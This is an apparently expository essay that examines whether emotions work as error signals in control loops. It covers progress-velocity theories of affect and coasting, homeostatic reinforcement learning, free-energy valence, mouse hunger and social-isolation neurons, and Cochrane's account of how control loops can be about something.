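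Phan and Beck (2020), in *The Impact of Goal Progress Velocity on Affect*, offer a different explanation, that the effect of fast progress on feeling depends on what people expect from the next task. They ran two experiments, with 147 and 179 participants, on simulated work tasks that people were almost certain to complete. Faster progress led people to expect more time for the next task. Expecting more time made them happier only if they also expected that task to be enjoyable, in the first experiment, or to pay well, in the second. Someone who finishes the dishes quickly may get no pleasure from the speed if the next job is cleaning the oven.

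Carver and Scheier could reply that the first task is a subgoal of something larger, such as having a pleasant afternoon, and that the happiness reflects progress toward that larger goal. This is reasonable, since they arrange goals in a hierarchy, but it means that we cannot predict the feeling from how fast the dishes are getting done alone.

*Velocity Explains the Links between Personality States and Affect* (2017) tested the hypothesis that people feel good when acting in an extraverted way because they then see themselves as making faster progress. In two studies outside the laboratory, each two weeks long, people repeatedly reported what they were doing and feeling. Such reports can't easily show whether the good mood or the sense of progress came first, since a cheerful person may also judge the same progress more generously.

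In *Divergent effects of distance versus velocity disturbances on emotional experiences*, Beck, Scholer and Hughes separate two kinds of setback that most studies combine. One changes how far a person is from the goal, as when a computer crash deletes ten pages of a thesis. The other changes how fast the person can move toward it, as when a broken wrist slows typing. They found that the two kinds affect emotions differently, so a theory of emotion needs to account for both.

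### Easing off when things go well

A car's cruise control gives the engine less fuel when the car goes too fast and more when it goes too slowly. If good feeling is the error of a loop that regulates progress, people who feel good about their progress should reduce their effort until they slow to the standard rate. Carver and Scheier call this coasting. The theory predicts that Ana, who wrote eight pages when she expected five, will write fewer next week.

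In Carver and Scheier's theory, people reduce their good feelings without trying to, by putting in less effort. This is a different answer to Slime Mold Time Mold's argument that happiness cannot be an error signal because nobody tries to get rid of it.

Coasting makes sense because people have more than one goal. Carver proposed that feeling bad about a goal raises its priority and that feeling good about it lowers its priority, so that effort can go to something more urgent. If Ana is ahead on her thesis, she might use the week to call her mother or fix the sink. Carver built on the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's 1967 argument that emotions interrupt one activity so that another can take over.

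Fulford and colleagues looked for coasting in the daily lives of 24 people, 12 with bipolar disorder in remission and 12 with no history of mood disorder. Each person chose three goals for the coming weeks. The researchers' examples included eating two healthy meals a day and spending two hours a day on a work project. Three times a day for 21 days, participants rated on five-point scales how much effort they had made toward each goal, how much closer they had come to it, and how much closer they expected to get by the next report. The researchers could then compare progress with expectations recorded beforehand.

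When progress beat expectations by one point, effort fell by an average of 0.34 points in the following period. When progress fell short by one point, effort rose by 0.25. Among people without bipolar disorder, effort fell by 0.50 after good progress and rose by only 0.16 after poor progress, a rise that was not statistically reliable in such a small group. Coasting, the less intuitive half of the prediction, was therefore the stronger effect in this group. People with bipolar disorder coasted less, with a drop of 0.19. Fulford and colleagues suggest that reduced coasting could let an early success build into mania, because effort would stay high instead of easing off.

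There are simpler explanations for the drop in effort. Suppose a person's effort varies randomly around 2 on the scale. After an unusually energetic morning, rated 3, progress will probably exceed expectations, and by evening effort will probably be back near 2. This would appear in the data as good progress followed by less effort, although no feedback was involved. Daily goals cause a similar problem, because someone who planned to spend an hour with his son and has done so by lunchtime doesn't need to spend another that day. The results barely changed when Fulford and colleagues allowed for the time of day, but that doesn't fully answer either objection. Random variation alone would not explain why the two groups differed.

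The study also didn't measure feelings, so it can't show that feeling good caused anyone to coast. Thürmer, Scheier and Carver tested this experimentally in *On the mechanics of goal striving*. Unexpectedly fast progress led people to reduce their effort on the goal and perform better on an alternative one. The first experiment showed that positive feedback made people feel better, and the second found that this feeling helped cause both changes. Because the experimenters controlled the feedback, a random burst of energy can't explain the apparent success before the drop in effort.

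Coasting also seems to depend on how close the goal is. *Dynamics of multiple-goal pursuit* (Louro, Pieters and Zeelenberg, 2007) reports a diary study and two experiments. Positive feelings led people near a goal to ease off and turn to another one, but led people far from it to try harder. Louro and colleagues attribute this difference to expectations. Someone with a long way to go takes early success as a sign that the goal is achievable, which someone close to it already knew.

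This is a problem for the simplest form of the theory, in which effort depends on the rate of progress, not distance. It predicts that Ana will coast after a good week, but with 180 pages to go, the week should encourage her. Carver and Scheier could appeal to the vague sense of confidence or doubt that, according to Rasmussen and colleagues, the second loop creates along with the feeling. Confidence might increase effort when success is uncertain, even though the feeling reduces it. This is plausible, but good progress could then lead to either more effort or less, so Carver and Scheier would have to say in advance which effect will be larger.

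Positive feelings often go with greater effort in ordinary life. According to a research summary from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, students who feel more positive about their major are more likely to study for their classes. This doesn't contradict the coasting prediction, because liking a subject is different from being ahead of schedule in it. In experiments, good moods induced by unrelated means have had mixed effects on effort, but the prediction concerns feelings about progress on the goal itself.

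### Reward as a fall in drive

Carver and Scheier begin with goals that people already have. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, begin with the body's set points and ask how an animal learns to stay near them. They build on reinforcement learning, a theory in which an agent tries actions and gradually comes to favor those that bring the most reward. The theory usually takes the rewards as given. They point out that this can become circular, because psychologists say that animals seek reward and then define reward as what animals seek.

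To avoid the circle, they define reward as a fall in drive, that is, in the body's distance from its set points. They took the idea from the psychologist Clark Hull, whose drive-reduction theory dominated research on motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. If H is the body's state and K is what a drink or a meal adds to it, then

reward = D(H) − D(H + K),

where D is the drive.

Suppose the drive is the square of a water deficit, and a drink supplies 2 units of water.

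| Deficit before drinking | Drive before | Deficit after | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | −4 |

The same drink is very rewarding to a thirsty animal, slightly rewarding to one that is nearly satisfied, and punishing to one that needs no water. In the first two rows, the drink reduces the deficit by 2 units, so if reward depended only on how fast the deficit shrank, both drinks would be equally rewarding. Squaring the deficit makes reward depend on the starting deficit as well as the change.

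It also makes the animal avoid risk. With a deficit of 6, a guaranteed drink of 2 units is worth 20. A coin toss between nothing and 4 units supplies the same amount of water on average, but it is worth either 0 or 32, which averages only 16.

For several needs at once, Keramati and Gutkin use a more general formula. If x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and so on are the distances of the body's variables from their set points, then

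D = (x<sub>1</sub><sup>n</sup> + x<sub>2</sub><sup>n</sup> + …)<sup>1/m</sup>.

The published versions of the formula disagree about the exponents. The 2014 paper requires n > m > 1. An earlier conference paper, *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (Keramati and Gutkin), gives the same formula but requires m > n > 2. A recent review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), requires m > n > 1, but it uses m for the power inside the brackets, so its condition matches the 2014 paper's. With a single need, the drive in the 2014 notation is x<sup>n/m</sup>, and a drink is worth more to a thirstier animal only if n/m is greater than 1. The power inside the brackets must therefore be larger than the root outside, as in the 2014 paper.

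The squared deficit in the table fits this condition with n = 4 and m = 2. With those values, a second need also lowers the value of meeting the first. For an animal with a water deficit of 6 and no other need, the drink is worth 20. If the animal also has a food deficit of 6, the drink reduces its drive from √(6<sup>4</sup> + 6<sup>4</sup>), about 50.9, to √(4<sup>4</sup> + 6<sup>4</sup>), about 39.4, so the drink is worth about 11.5. Keramati and Gutkin use this to explain why a strong need makes animals less interested in rewards that meet a different need.

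### Why this reward keeps the body stable

An animal that seeks this kind of reward will also keep its body as close as possible to its set points over time, provided that it values later rewards less than earlier ones. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. If the drive starts at D<sub>0</sub> and then takes the values D<sub>1</sub>, D<sub>2</sub>, D<sub>3</sub> and so on, the animal's total discounted reward is

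(D<sub>0</sub> − D<sub>1</sub>) + γ(D<sub>1</sub> − D<sub>2</sub>) + γ²(D<sub>2</sub> − D<sub>3</sub>) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice, once with a minus sign and once, multiplied by a further γ, with a plus sign. Collecting these pairs gives

total reward = D<sub>0</sub> − (1 − γ)(D<sub>1</sub> + γD<sub>2</sub> + γ²D<sub>3</sub> + …).

The second bracket is the total discounted deviation from the set points. The animal can't change D<sub>0</sub>, and 1 − γ is positive, so maximizing the total reward also minimizes the total deviation.

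The proof depends on the discount factor γ being less than 1. Suppose one animal's water deficit goes from 6 to 2 to 0, while another's goes from 6 to 10 to 0. Their drives are 36, 4, 0 and 36, 100, 0. Without discounting, each gets a total reward of 36, because the second animal recovers everything it lost when its deficit rose. An animal that didn't discount would therefore have no reason to avoid this dangerous detour. If γ is 0.9, the first animal's total is 32 + 0.9 × 4 = 35.6 and the second's is −64 + 0.9 × 100 = 26. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals need to discount future rewards to stay physiologically stable.

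This result follows from a definition, so it would hold even if no animal's brain worked this way. It also doesn't require a stored target. Keramati and Gutkin note that the same kind of equation can describe a system with only a settling point, which takes the place of the set point. So even if the model fits an animal's behavior well, that would not show that the animal has a set point.

### Acting on a forecast

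Hull's theory had trouble with animals that act before they have any deficit. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which rats received alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after the same cue each day. Their temperature dropped markedly on the first day, but the drop faded away over eight days. On the ninth day, the rats got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm up at the cue, before there was any error to correct.

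The model learns to do the same in simulation, because warming up early reduces the total deviation over the following hours. This helps explain responses to predicted errors, which are a problem for simpler feedback theories. The animal doesn't need to sense a future error if it has learned what usually follows the cue. Yoshida and colleagues add that the same reasoning can justify making an error larger for a while. A fever, for instance, moves body temperature away from its usual level but helps the body fight an infection.

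Another objection to Hull was that food delivered straight into a vein does not reward animals, although it reduces their need. Similarly, in an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that delivered the same amount to their stomachs. Both routes satisfied their thirst equally well. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates from taste and other sensations how much a drink will reduce the drive, and rewards the animal on that basis before the water is absorbed. The estimate can be wrong, which would explain why animals like saccharin, which has no calories.

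Their simulation reproduces the pecking results, but they had set the estimated value of water sent to the stomach at zero, so the animals' indifference to it was partly built in. In their proposal, an animal's reward tracks an estimate of how far an error will shrink, rather than how far it actually shrinks. They add a separate term for very tasty food, which makes eating rewarding beyond what the body needs, and leave rewards with no known regulatory system, such as company and novelty, to future work.

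Keramati and Gutkin make no claim about feeling. In their theory, reward is a quantity that shapes what an animal learns to do, and the evidence for it in the key-pecking experiment was pecking. Yoshida and colleagues also present the theory as an account of motivation, learning and decision-making. The claim that a fall in drive feels good would need its own evidence. Adding it would make the theory a more precise version of the idea that happiness is the correction of an error.

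The reward prediction error is the part of the model closest to Carver and Scheier's affect. After each action, the learning process compares the reward the animal received with the reward it expected. If a thirsty animal expects a drink worth 20 and gets one, the prediction error is zero, just as Chloe's eight pages left her feeling neutral. Fulford and colleagues note a similar resemblance between their theory and the activity of dopamine neurons, which respond more strongly to an unexpected reward than to an expected one.

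### Valence and the fall of prediction error

*Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle* (Joffily and Coricelli, 2013) applies the idea of a shrinking error to prediction. According to neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, living things perceive and act in ways that keep a quantity called free energy low. Free energy is an upper limit on how surprising an organism's sensations are, given its model of the world. Under simplifying assumptions, keeping it low means reducing prediction error, the difference between the sensations an organism predicts and those it receives. An organism can do this by improving its predictions or by acting to make them come true. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can revise the expectation or put on a coat.

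Joffily and Coricelli define valence as the rate at which free energy falls. If F is free energy,

valence = −dF/dt.

In one account, valence is positive while free energy is falling and negative while it is rising. The second derivative, which shows whether the change is speeding up or slowing down, is then used to distinguish four emotions.

| | Change is speeding up | Change is slowing down |
|---|---|---|
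| Free energy is falling | Hope | Happiness |
| Free energy is rising | Fear | Unhappiness |

Relief comes when free energy switches from rising to falling, and disappointment when it switches from falling to rising. In this scheme, a person can't go from a negative emotion to a positive one without passing through relief.

Joffily and Coricelli also propose that negative valence raises the rate of learning and positive valence lowers it. When predictions are getting worse, the world has probably changed, so the organism should give more weight to new information. When predictions are getting better, it can rely more on what it already knows. To test this, they compared two simulated agents, one that estimated directly how changeable its world was and one that used valence to adjust its learning. This comparison can show whether valence would be useful, but not whether people's feelings follow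 the equation.

The paper claims more about feeling than Keramati and Gutkin do. It calls its model a "phenomenological account of emotion" and says that valence can describe subjective experience, among other things. But the simulated agent also has valence by the same definition, so the definition alone can't show that valence involves experience.

The most obvious counterexample is bad news that a person expected. A patient who is almost sure that a test will show cancer, and turns out to be right, has predicted correctly, yet few people would feel good at that moment. Joffily and Coricelli can reply that the brain makes predictions at many levels, each with its own valence. The result confirms a prediction about the test but violates a much deeper expectation of staying healthy. This may be right, and it would explain why people sometimes feel a little relief at finally knowing. But it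 explains the patient's distress only if the deeper level counts for more. Without a way to measure the levels separately, a defender could choose weights to fit whatever the patient feels.

Steady suffering is harder for the theory to explain. If a toothache has stayed the same for a week, free energy is constant and valence should be neutral. Joffily and Coricelli accept that a state can be neutral while surprise remains high, but the toothache still hurts. Carver and Scheier have a better answer, because their standard for progress need not be zero. A patient who wants the pain to ease but sees no progress falls short of that standard and should feel bad. But if the standard is the progress the patient expects, a patient who has given up hope of improvement should also feel neutral.

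The view that a feeling is the error itself explains why a toothache keeps hurting, since the error is still there. It less easily explains why Lawrence and colleagues' participants differed in mood although their final scores were the same. Perhaps pain, thirst and cold depend mostly on the size of an error, while cheerfulness and discouragement depend mostly on how fast it is shrinking or growing. Dental patients could help test this by rating their pain and mood separately as an anesthetic takes effect. If this is right, mood should improve most while the pain is falling fastest, and some of that improvement should fade once the pain settles at a lower level.

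## Has anyone found such loops in the brain?

Neuroscientists have found groups of neurons in mice that become active when the animal lacks food, water or company, and that push it to get what is missing. Switching these neurons on or off changes the animal's behavior, which is the best physiological evidence so far that an unpleasant state can be part of a regulating loop. However, the hunger neurons go quiet before the animal has eaten anything, when an error signal for a shortage of food should still be active.

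### Hunger neurons

AgRP neurons are named after agouti-related protein, one of the substances they release. They are in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps regulate hunger, thirst, temperature and sleep. According to Byrnes, the hormone ghrelin, from an empty stomach, excites them, while two other hormones, peptide YY from a full gut and leptin from fat cells, quiet them. The neurons make the animal want food. They also raise its pain tolerance and reduce its heat production, so a starving animal puts up with injury and saves energy.

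Optogenetics makes chosen neurons respond to light, so experimenters can turn them on. *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2015) states that mice that have just eaten their fill eat voraciously when light activates their AgRP neurons, and that mice stop eating if researchers silence or destroy those neurons. The neurons are part of a negative feedback loop, because a lack of food excites them, they make the animal eat, and eating quiets them.

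The activity of these neurons also seems to be unpleasant. *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (Betley et al., 2015) found that mice avoided having their AgRP neurons activated, so a mouse may eat partly to end a bad state. *Researchers Discover How Hunger Boosts Learning About Food in Mice* (2021), a news release from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, reports that signs of food quiet AgRP neurons through a network elsewhere in the brain. When the researchers blocked that network, mice had great difficulty learning to use such signs to get food. The researchers suggest that each drop in the unpleasant activity works as a reward. This resembles Keramati and Gutkin's idea that reward is a fall in drive, except that here the fall comes before the food.

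### Quiet before the first bite

Chen and colleagues measured the activity of AgRP neurons without artificially stimulating them. They made the neurons fluoresce when active and recorded the light through an optical fiber. When mice that had fasted overnight received a pellet of chow, the signal fell by 37%, and 96% of that drop came before the first bite. Most of the drop took about 20 seconds. A rubber stopper of similar size had little effect. Peanut butter quieted the neurons more than chow did, even when the mice could see and smell it but not reach it.

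If the firing of AgRP neurons measured how far the body's energy is below its target, it should stay high until the animal has absorbed some food. Looking at a pellet for 20 seconds does not reduce a mouse's energy shortage.

The error-signal view could still hold if the neurons respond to a forecast of the deficit. Knowable Magazine's *Neurons that make us feel hangry* describes supporting evidence from mice that ate a calorie-free gel. Their AgRP neurons quieted only briefly, and responded less to each bite as the mice learned that the gel contained no nutrients. Calories in the gut quieted the neurons more reliably. The brain thus seems to predict what a food will provide and to revise the prediction when the calories don't arrive. But peanut butter also quieted the neurons of mice that had eaten all they wanted. Those mice had little or no deficit to repair, so a predicted deficit doesn't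 fully explain the neurons' response.

Alternatively, the error could be the absence of food within reach, which does fall to zero when food appears. Chen and colleagues suggest that AgRP neurons mainly drive the search for food, and *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* similarly proposes that the drop in firing may stop the search so that the meal can begin. But then something else has to keep the mouse eating.

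In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016), Chen, Lin and colleagues found that the effect of the firing outlasts the firing. They used light to activate the AgRP neurons of well-fed mice for an hour with no food present, then turned off the light and offered food. The mice ate nearly as much as they would have after a night without food. Even one minute of stimulation raised the amount they ate in the next hour from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. The effect grew with longer stimulation, leveled off at about 30 minutes, and weakened only modestly when the researchers waited half an hour before offering food.

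This resembles the integral term in an industrial controller, which keeps a heater running after the error has gone. Some part of the brain that receives the AgRP neurons' signals seems to build up a lasting effect, and a later study, *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* (2019), attributes it to neuropeptide Y, which the neurons also release. Activating thirst neurons while water was available produced about 508 licks, compared with 3 in unstimulated mice, but activating them for an hour before water was available had no effect on later drinking. Thirst was Slime Mold Time Mold's clearest example of an error signal, and it fits that description better than hunger does.

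These results make it hard to equate hunger with AgRP activity. People don't usually stop feeling hungry when dinner arrives, and many feel hungrier. If mice are similar, their hunger continues or grows while the neurons go quiet. The unpleasantness of AgRP activity is also disputed, because the 2016 study found it positively reinforcing, meaning that mice tended to repeat whatever brought it on. *Obesity*, a 2021 review, suggests that both findings could be right if the activity is rewarding when food is available and unpleasant when it isn't. Whether hunger feels good or bad would then depend on the animal's chance of eating as well as its need for food.

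### Mice that miss company

In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar loop that regulates social contact. They studied adult female mice, because males often fight or mate when they meet. They isolated one mouse from her sisters for up to five days. On the first, third and fifth days, they put her in a new cage with one sister for ten minutes and measured how long she spent approaching, sniffing, grooming or crawling under the sister.

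In all six strains tested, isolated mice sought more contact than they had before the separation. This "rebound" was weak in the BALB/c and DBA strains, moderate in C57BL/6J, C3H/HeJ and SWR/J, and strong in FVB/NJ. It grew over the first five days of isolation and then leveled off, and an hour together satisfied the need that had built up by then. Isolated FVB mice were no more anxious than others in standard tests and no more interested in objects, so general agitation doesn't explain the rebound.

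The researchers used a miniature microscope to record neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the hypothalamus. One set, which they call isolation neurons, was active while the mouse was alone and quieted promptly when her sister arrived. A separate set, which they call reunion neurons, did the reverse. The more active the isolation neurons were, the stronger the rebound. Food, a pup, a strange female and being held up by the tail did not affect the two sets the way a reunion with a sister did.

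The researchers then used light to turn each set on or off.

| Manipulation | Effect on contact with other mice | Effect on choice of place |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation neurons on | More contact, even in mice living in groups | Mice avoided the chamber where it happened |
| Isolation neurons off | Less contact after isolation | Not reported |
| Isolation neurons' output to the lateral habenula on | No change | Mice avoided the chamber |
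| Isolation neurons' output to the arcuate nucleus on | No change | No avoidance |
| Reunion neurons on | Less contact after isolation, no change in mice living in groups | Mice preferred the chamber |
| Reunion neurons off | No change | Not reported |

The groups were small, mostly six to eleven mice, but the experiments provide causal evidence. Activating the isolation neurons before a reunion also increased contact afterward, and longer activation increased it more.

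The two middle rows of the table matter most for theories of emotion. Activating the isolation neurons' connection to the lateral habenula, a region that processes unpleasant events, made mice avoid a place but did not make them more sociable. Activating the connection to the arcuate nucleus, where the AgRP neurons are, reduced eating without causing avoidance. The unpleasantness of isolation and the urge for company therefore depend on at least partly separate connections. This supports Byrnes's doubt that a governor has a single signal that could be the emotion. If loneliness were simply the error signal, it would presumably be the firing of the isolation neurons, but in these mice that firing has several effects, and only some of them are unpleasant.

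The word "loneliness" also overstates what avoiding a chamber shows. The avoidance shows that mice will act to prevent the activity, which is what neuroscientists usually mean by negative valence in an animal. It doesn't show that the activity is a feeling, or that a mouse alone in a cage feels what a lonely person feels. A person can be lonely even at a crowded party. No one knows whether people have the same circuit, as the Yale neuroscientist Steve Chang told The Transmitter in *Soft touch quells loneliness in mice*, although many other functions of the hypothalamus are similar in mice and humans.

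The last row of the table is a problem for the researchers' explanation. About 80% of the reunion neurons are inhibitory, and some connect directly to the isolation neurons. If reunion neurons signal that the mouse has had enough company, turning them off should have prolonged the rebound, but it didn't. Liu and colleagues suggest that their method may have missed some of the neurons, or that mice have other ways of registering that they've had enough. Either could be true, but so far the evidence that reunion neurons can reduce social need is better than the evidence that they are necessary for reducing it.

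Other experiments on the same region have given less consistent results. In the first version of *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior*, Zhao and colleagues labeled preoptic neurons that were active after isolated females met another mouse. Temporarily silencing these neurons reduced sniffing and ultrasonic calls, while destroying them reduced mounting but not sniffing or calls. Activating them produced calls but no extra sniffing or mounting. A reviewer pointed out that the labeled cells might have been involved in social behavior generally, because the researchers had not labeled cells in group-housed mice for comparison. These may not be the cells that Liu and colleagues studied, but the conflicting results are a reason not to rely on any single way of manipulating a circuit.

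### Touch as the sensor

Liu and colleagues also tried to find out which sense a mouse uses to detect company. Sight was not essential, since FVB mice, which go blind from an inherited disease, had the same rebound as a sighted version of the strain. Hearing and smell were not enough. A mouse separated from two sisters by a slotted divider for three days could hear and smell them, but it rebounded as strongly as a mouse that had lived alone.

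Touch seemed to be what satisfied the mice. A drug that dulls touch prolonged the rebound, as though contact took longer to satisfy them. Isolated FVB mice also preferred a tunnel lined with soft cloth to a bare plastic one. Thirty trips through a soft tunnel, which took about ten minutes, reduced the rebound when the mouse next met her sister, but thirty trips through a bare tunnel did not. Soft touch inhibited more than 90% of the 15 isolation neurons recorded and excited about 35% of the 27 reunion neurons.

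The tunnel fools a mouse in roughly the way that string around the coil fools a thermostat. The mouse is still alone, but its brain and behavior partly respond as if it had company. A passive balance has no sensor to fool, so the experiment is strong evidence of a real feedback loop.

One result doesn't fit the comparison with a thermostat. Mice that had lacked certain touch-sensing neurons all their lives because of a genetic change showed a smaller rebound than normal after isolation. If touch tells a mouse that it has company, these mice should have been permanently short of it and eager for contact. Liu and colleagues conclude that the missing neurons made the mice less sensitive to their social surroundings. That is reasonable, because an animal that has never felt much contact may not notice when it stops. But it suggests that the loop responds to a drop in touch from what the animal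 is used to, not just to a low level of touch.

In young mice, smell seems to matter. Iyilikci, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Age-specific regulation of sociability by hypothalamic Agrp neurons*, found that isolation activates AgRP neurons, which drive hunger, in mice from weaning through adolescence but not in adults. Silencing these neurons made isolated juveniles less sociable, and activating them made young mice more sociable, but neither worked in adults. Reunion with siblings quickly quieted the neurons, but only if the young mice could smell. An unfamiliar adult male did not quiet them.

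This complicates the idea of one governor for each need. In a young mouse, AgRP neurons become active when it lacks either food or company, so we can't tell from their overall activity whether the mouse is hungry or lonely. Perhaps different AgRP neurons respond to the two needs, or perhaps other parts of the brain distinguish between them.

### Is there a target in the circuit?

Feedback doesn't require a stored target, and Byrnes doubts that the hunger circuit has one. Asked whether AgRP neurons have a set point, a comparator and an error signal, he answers, "well, kinda, but not really per se". He compares his view with Berridge's 2004 discussion of settling points, which are levels at which opposing influences balance.

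The arithmetic shows why the answer can be "kinda". Suppose isolation neurons have a steady tendency to fire, a, and each unit of touch, s, lowers their activity by b. Their activity is then

A = a − bs = b(a/b − s),

until it reaches zero. The right-hand side is a gain, b, multiplied by an error, the difference between the touch that the mouse is getting and a target of a/b. A neuron with a steady drive and one inhibitory input can therefore do the work of a comparator, even though no separate part of it holds the target.

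Hunger is more complicated because several signals act on the same neurons. In a similarly simplified form,

A = a + ghrelin − leptin − peptide YY − signs of food.

Many combinations would bring this total to zero. A fat mouse, with plenty of leptin, could reach zero with an emptier gut than a thin mouse, and the sight of peanut butter could bring either mouse closer. So the circuit may not target any single amount of fat, food or energy. The weight a mouse settles at could depend on the food around it, as the settling-point view predicts. There could still be a set point for body fat elsewhere in the brain, but AgRP neurons don't provide clear evidence of one.

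The circuit for company poses a different problem. A mouse gets no touch from other mice whether it has been alone for one day or five, so the equation gives the same activity, but the rebound is larger after five days. The isolation neurons also quiet promptly at a reunion, while the mouse may keep seeking extra contact for up to an hour. Something must keep a record of past contact. Catherine Dulac, who led the study, told The Transmitter that the brain has "some type of 'counter'" for such needs. The regulated variable might therefore be the amount of company over several days rather than at any one moment.

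Comparing mice in complete isolation also can't distinguish a high target from a high gain. After three days alone, the isolation neurons fired more strongly in FVB mice than in C57 mice. FVB mice might need more company, or they might react more strongly to the same shortage. Suppose one mouse has a target of 10 units of touch and a gain of 2, and another has a target of 5 and a gain of 4. In complete isolation, both have an activity of 20. If each gets 5 units of touch, the first drops to 10 and the second to 0. Researchers could tell the two apart by giving mice different amounts of contact and finding the amount at which their isolation neurons stop responding.

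Another difference, raised by the biologist Yuki Oka in The Transmitter's report, is that a mouse will die without food or water but not without company. Any target for company must therefore be based on something other than immediate survival, and it could vary much more with a mouse's strain and experience than a target for body temperature can.

### When isolation lasts

In *Neural Mechanisms of Social Homeostasis*, Cressy, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue that animals have a set point for social contact and that experience can change it. They propose that a detector measures the amount and quality of contact, a control center compares this with the set point, and an effector makes the animal seek or avoid company. The animal tolerates a range around the set point without doing anything. In their model, long isolation lowers the set point and narrows this range, so the amount of company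 the animal used to enjoy becomes too much.

For now, this is a framework rather than a discovery. The brain areas that Cressy and colleagues assign to each part are candidates, and none of the experiments they review identifies neurons that store a social set point. The model does offer an explanation for a recent finding. *Extended amygdala orchestrates social motivation in socially isolated mice* (Grammer, Dryer and colleagues, 2026) found that young mice wanted company less and feared it more after prolonged isolation. A simple theory in which social need keeps building up would predict that the most isolated animals are the most eager for company. The researchers traced the loss of desire to a connection between the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, which is involved in anxiety, and the nucleus accumbens, which is involved in reward.

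A lower set point could explain why these mice avoid others, but so could fear unrelated to any set point. Giving the mice even less company could help tell these explanations apart. Suppose a mouse has grown used to a short daily visit from one other mouse, and the researchers stop the visits. If isolation has lowered its set point to about that much company, it should start seeking contact again, though it would still avoid a crowd. If it avoids others only out of fear, it should be relieved, or at least no more eager for contact than before.

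## How can a control loop be about something?

A thermostat's error is only an amount, such as four degrees, and so is the firing rate of a solitary mouse's isolation neurons. Fear also comes in amounts, but it is fear of something, such as a dog, and anger is anger at someone. Philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality. If emotions have it and error signals don't, an emotion can't simply be an error signal.

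An emotion can have two kinds of object. When a dog frightens a walker, the dog is the particular object of her fear. Fear in general has a formal object, danger, the property something must have for fear of it to be appropriate. The formal object of sadness is loss. Fear of a harmless dog is therefore mistaken, even though the dog is there. A control theory has to explain both how fear can be about the dog and how it can be mistaken.

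The philosopher Tom Cochrane starts from this problem in *The Emotional Mind* (2018). He notes that people blame each other for fearing harmless things, and that someone who is afraid a vase will break is committed to being sad if it does and relieved if it doesn't. Theories that equate emotions with bodily feelings face the same difficulty as control theories, because a pounding heart is an event inside the body and has no obvious connection with a vase. Theories that equate emotions with judgments avoid this difficulty but must explain how cats and babies can have emotions. Cochrane answers that some very simple control loops are about something before the animal has any beliefs or desires.

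### A creature that backs away from heat

Success semantics is the philosophical view that a mental state is about whatever makes the actions based on it succeed. A state is about a chair if it enables someone to deal successfully with the chair, for instance by sitting on it. But sitting down seems to require two states, a perception of the chair and a desire to sit. Cochrane, in *Precis of The Emotional Mind*, finds it implausible that both appeared at once, so he looks for a single state that could serve as both.

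His example is a simple creature with a heat detector that makes it move backward. Near a heat source, the detector is very active and the creature backs away. As it does, less heat reaches it, so the detector becomes less active and the creature eventually stops. If the heat rises again, it starts moving again. The detector's activity both indicates heat and makes the creature avoid it. A similar loop can make an animal seek something good, as when a lack of food activates a hunger detector that triggers feeding.

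Cochrane calls such a state a "valent representation", and gives five conditions for one:

1. The creature is alive.
2. The object is a type of thing or a property, such as heat.
3. A sign of the object raises or lowers activity in a detector inside the creature.
4. The detector's activity triggers a specific response that is physically distinct from it.
5. The response can reduce the object's power to keep triggering it.

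The state is about whatever conditions the response can regulate. Its valence lies in how the creature treats those conditions. By moving away from heat, the creature treats it as bad, so it doesn't need a separate representation of heat as bad.

A household thermostat appears to meet every condition except the first. So Cochrane holds that an error signal can be about something if it belongs to a living thing. Klein, in a review of *The Emotional Mind*, explains that "living" means roughly that many control loops work together to maintain the system, and that Cochrane allows for artificial systems with something analogous to life.

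This partly explains fear of dogs, but not yet fear of one particular dog, because the second condition mentions only types and properties. Cochrane thinks that tracking a unique individual is the most sophisticated kind of representation people have, and requires a story about that individual's past. But a person can be angry at a stranger who has just pushed past her without knowing anything else about him. Presumably she sees who pushed her, and seeing him gives her anger its particular object. If so, the loop explains only part of what her anger is about.

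### Hormones, beans and prairie dogs

Requiring life still allows some regulation that seems to have nothing to do with the mind. Klein's example is aldosterone, a hormone the body releases when blood pressure falls. It makes the kidneys retain sodium, which raises the pressure again. Aldosterone is a good indicator of blood pressure and belongs to a self-maintaining system, so by Cochrane's standard it seems to represent blood pressure. Klein doubts this, or at least thinks it needs more argument. Cochrane could accept the result, since he doesn't claim that every valent representation is an emotion or is felt. But then being about something, in this sense, would be common throughout the body and would do little to distinguish fear from salt regulation.

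Klein also doubts that simple loops divide neatly into approach and avoidance. A hungry *C. elegans* worm searches at random, so any given move is as likely to take it away from a bit of food as toward it. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described simple vehicles that circle a light at a fixed distance, which is neither attraction nor aversion. Cochrane uses the contrast between approach and avoidance to explain why pleasure and pain are opposites. If Klein is right, Cochrane would have to add more kinds of valence or explain why these two are special.

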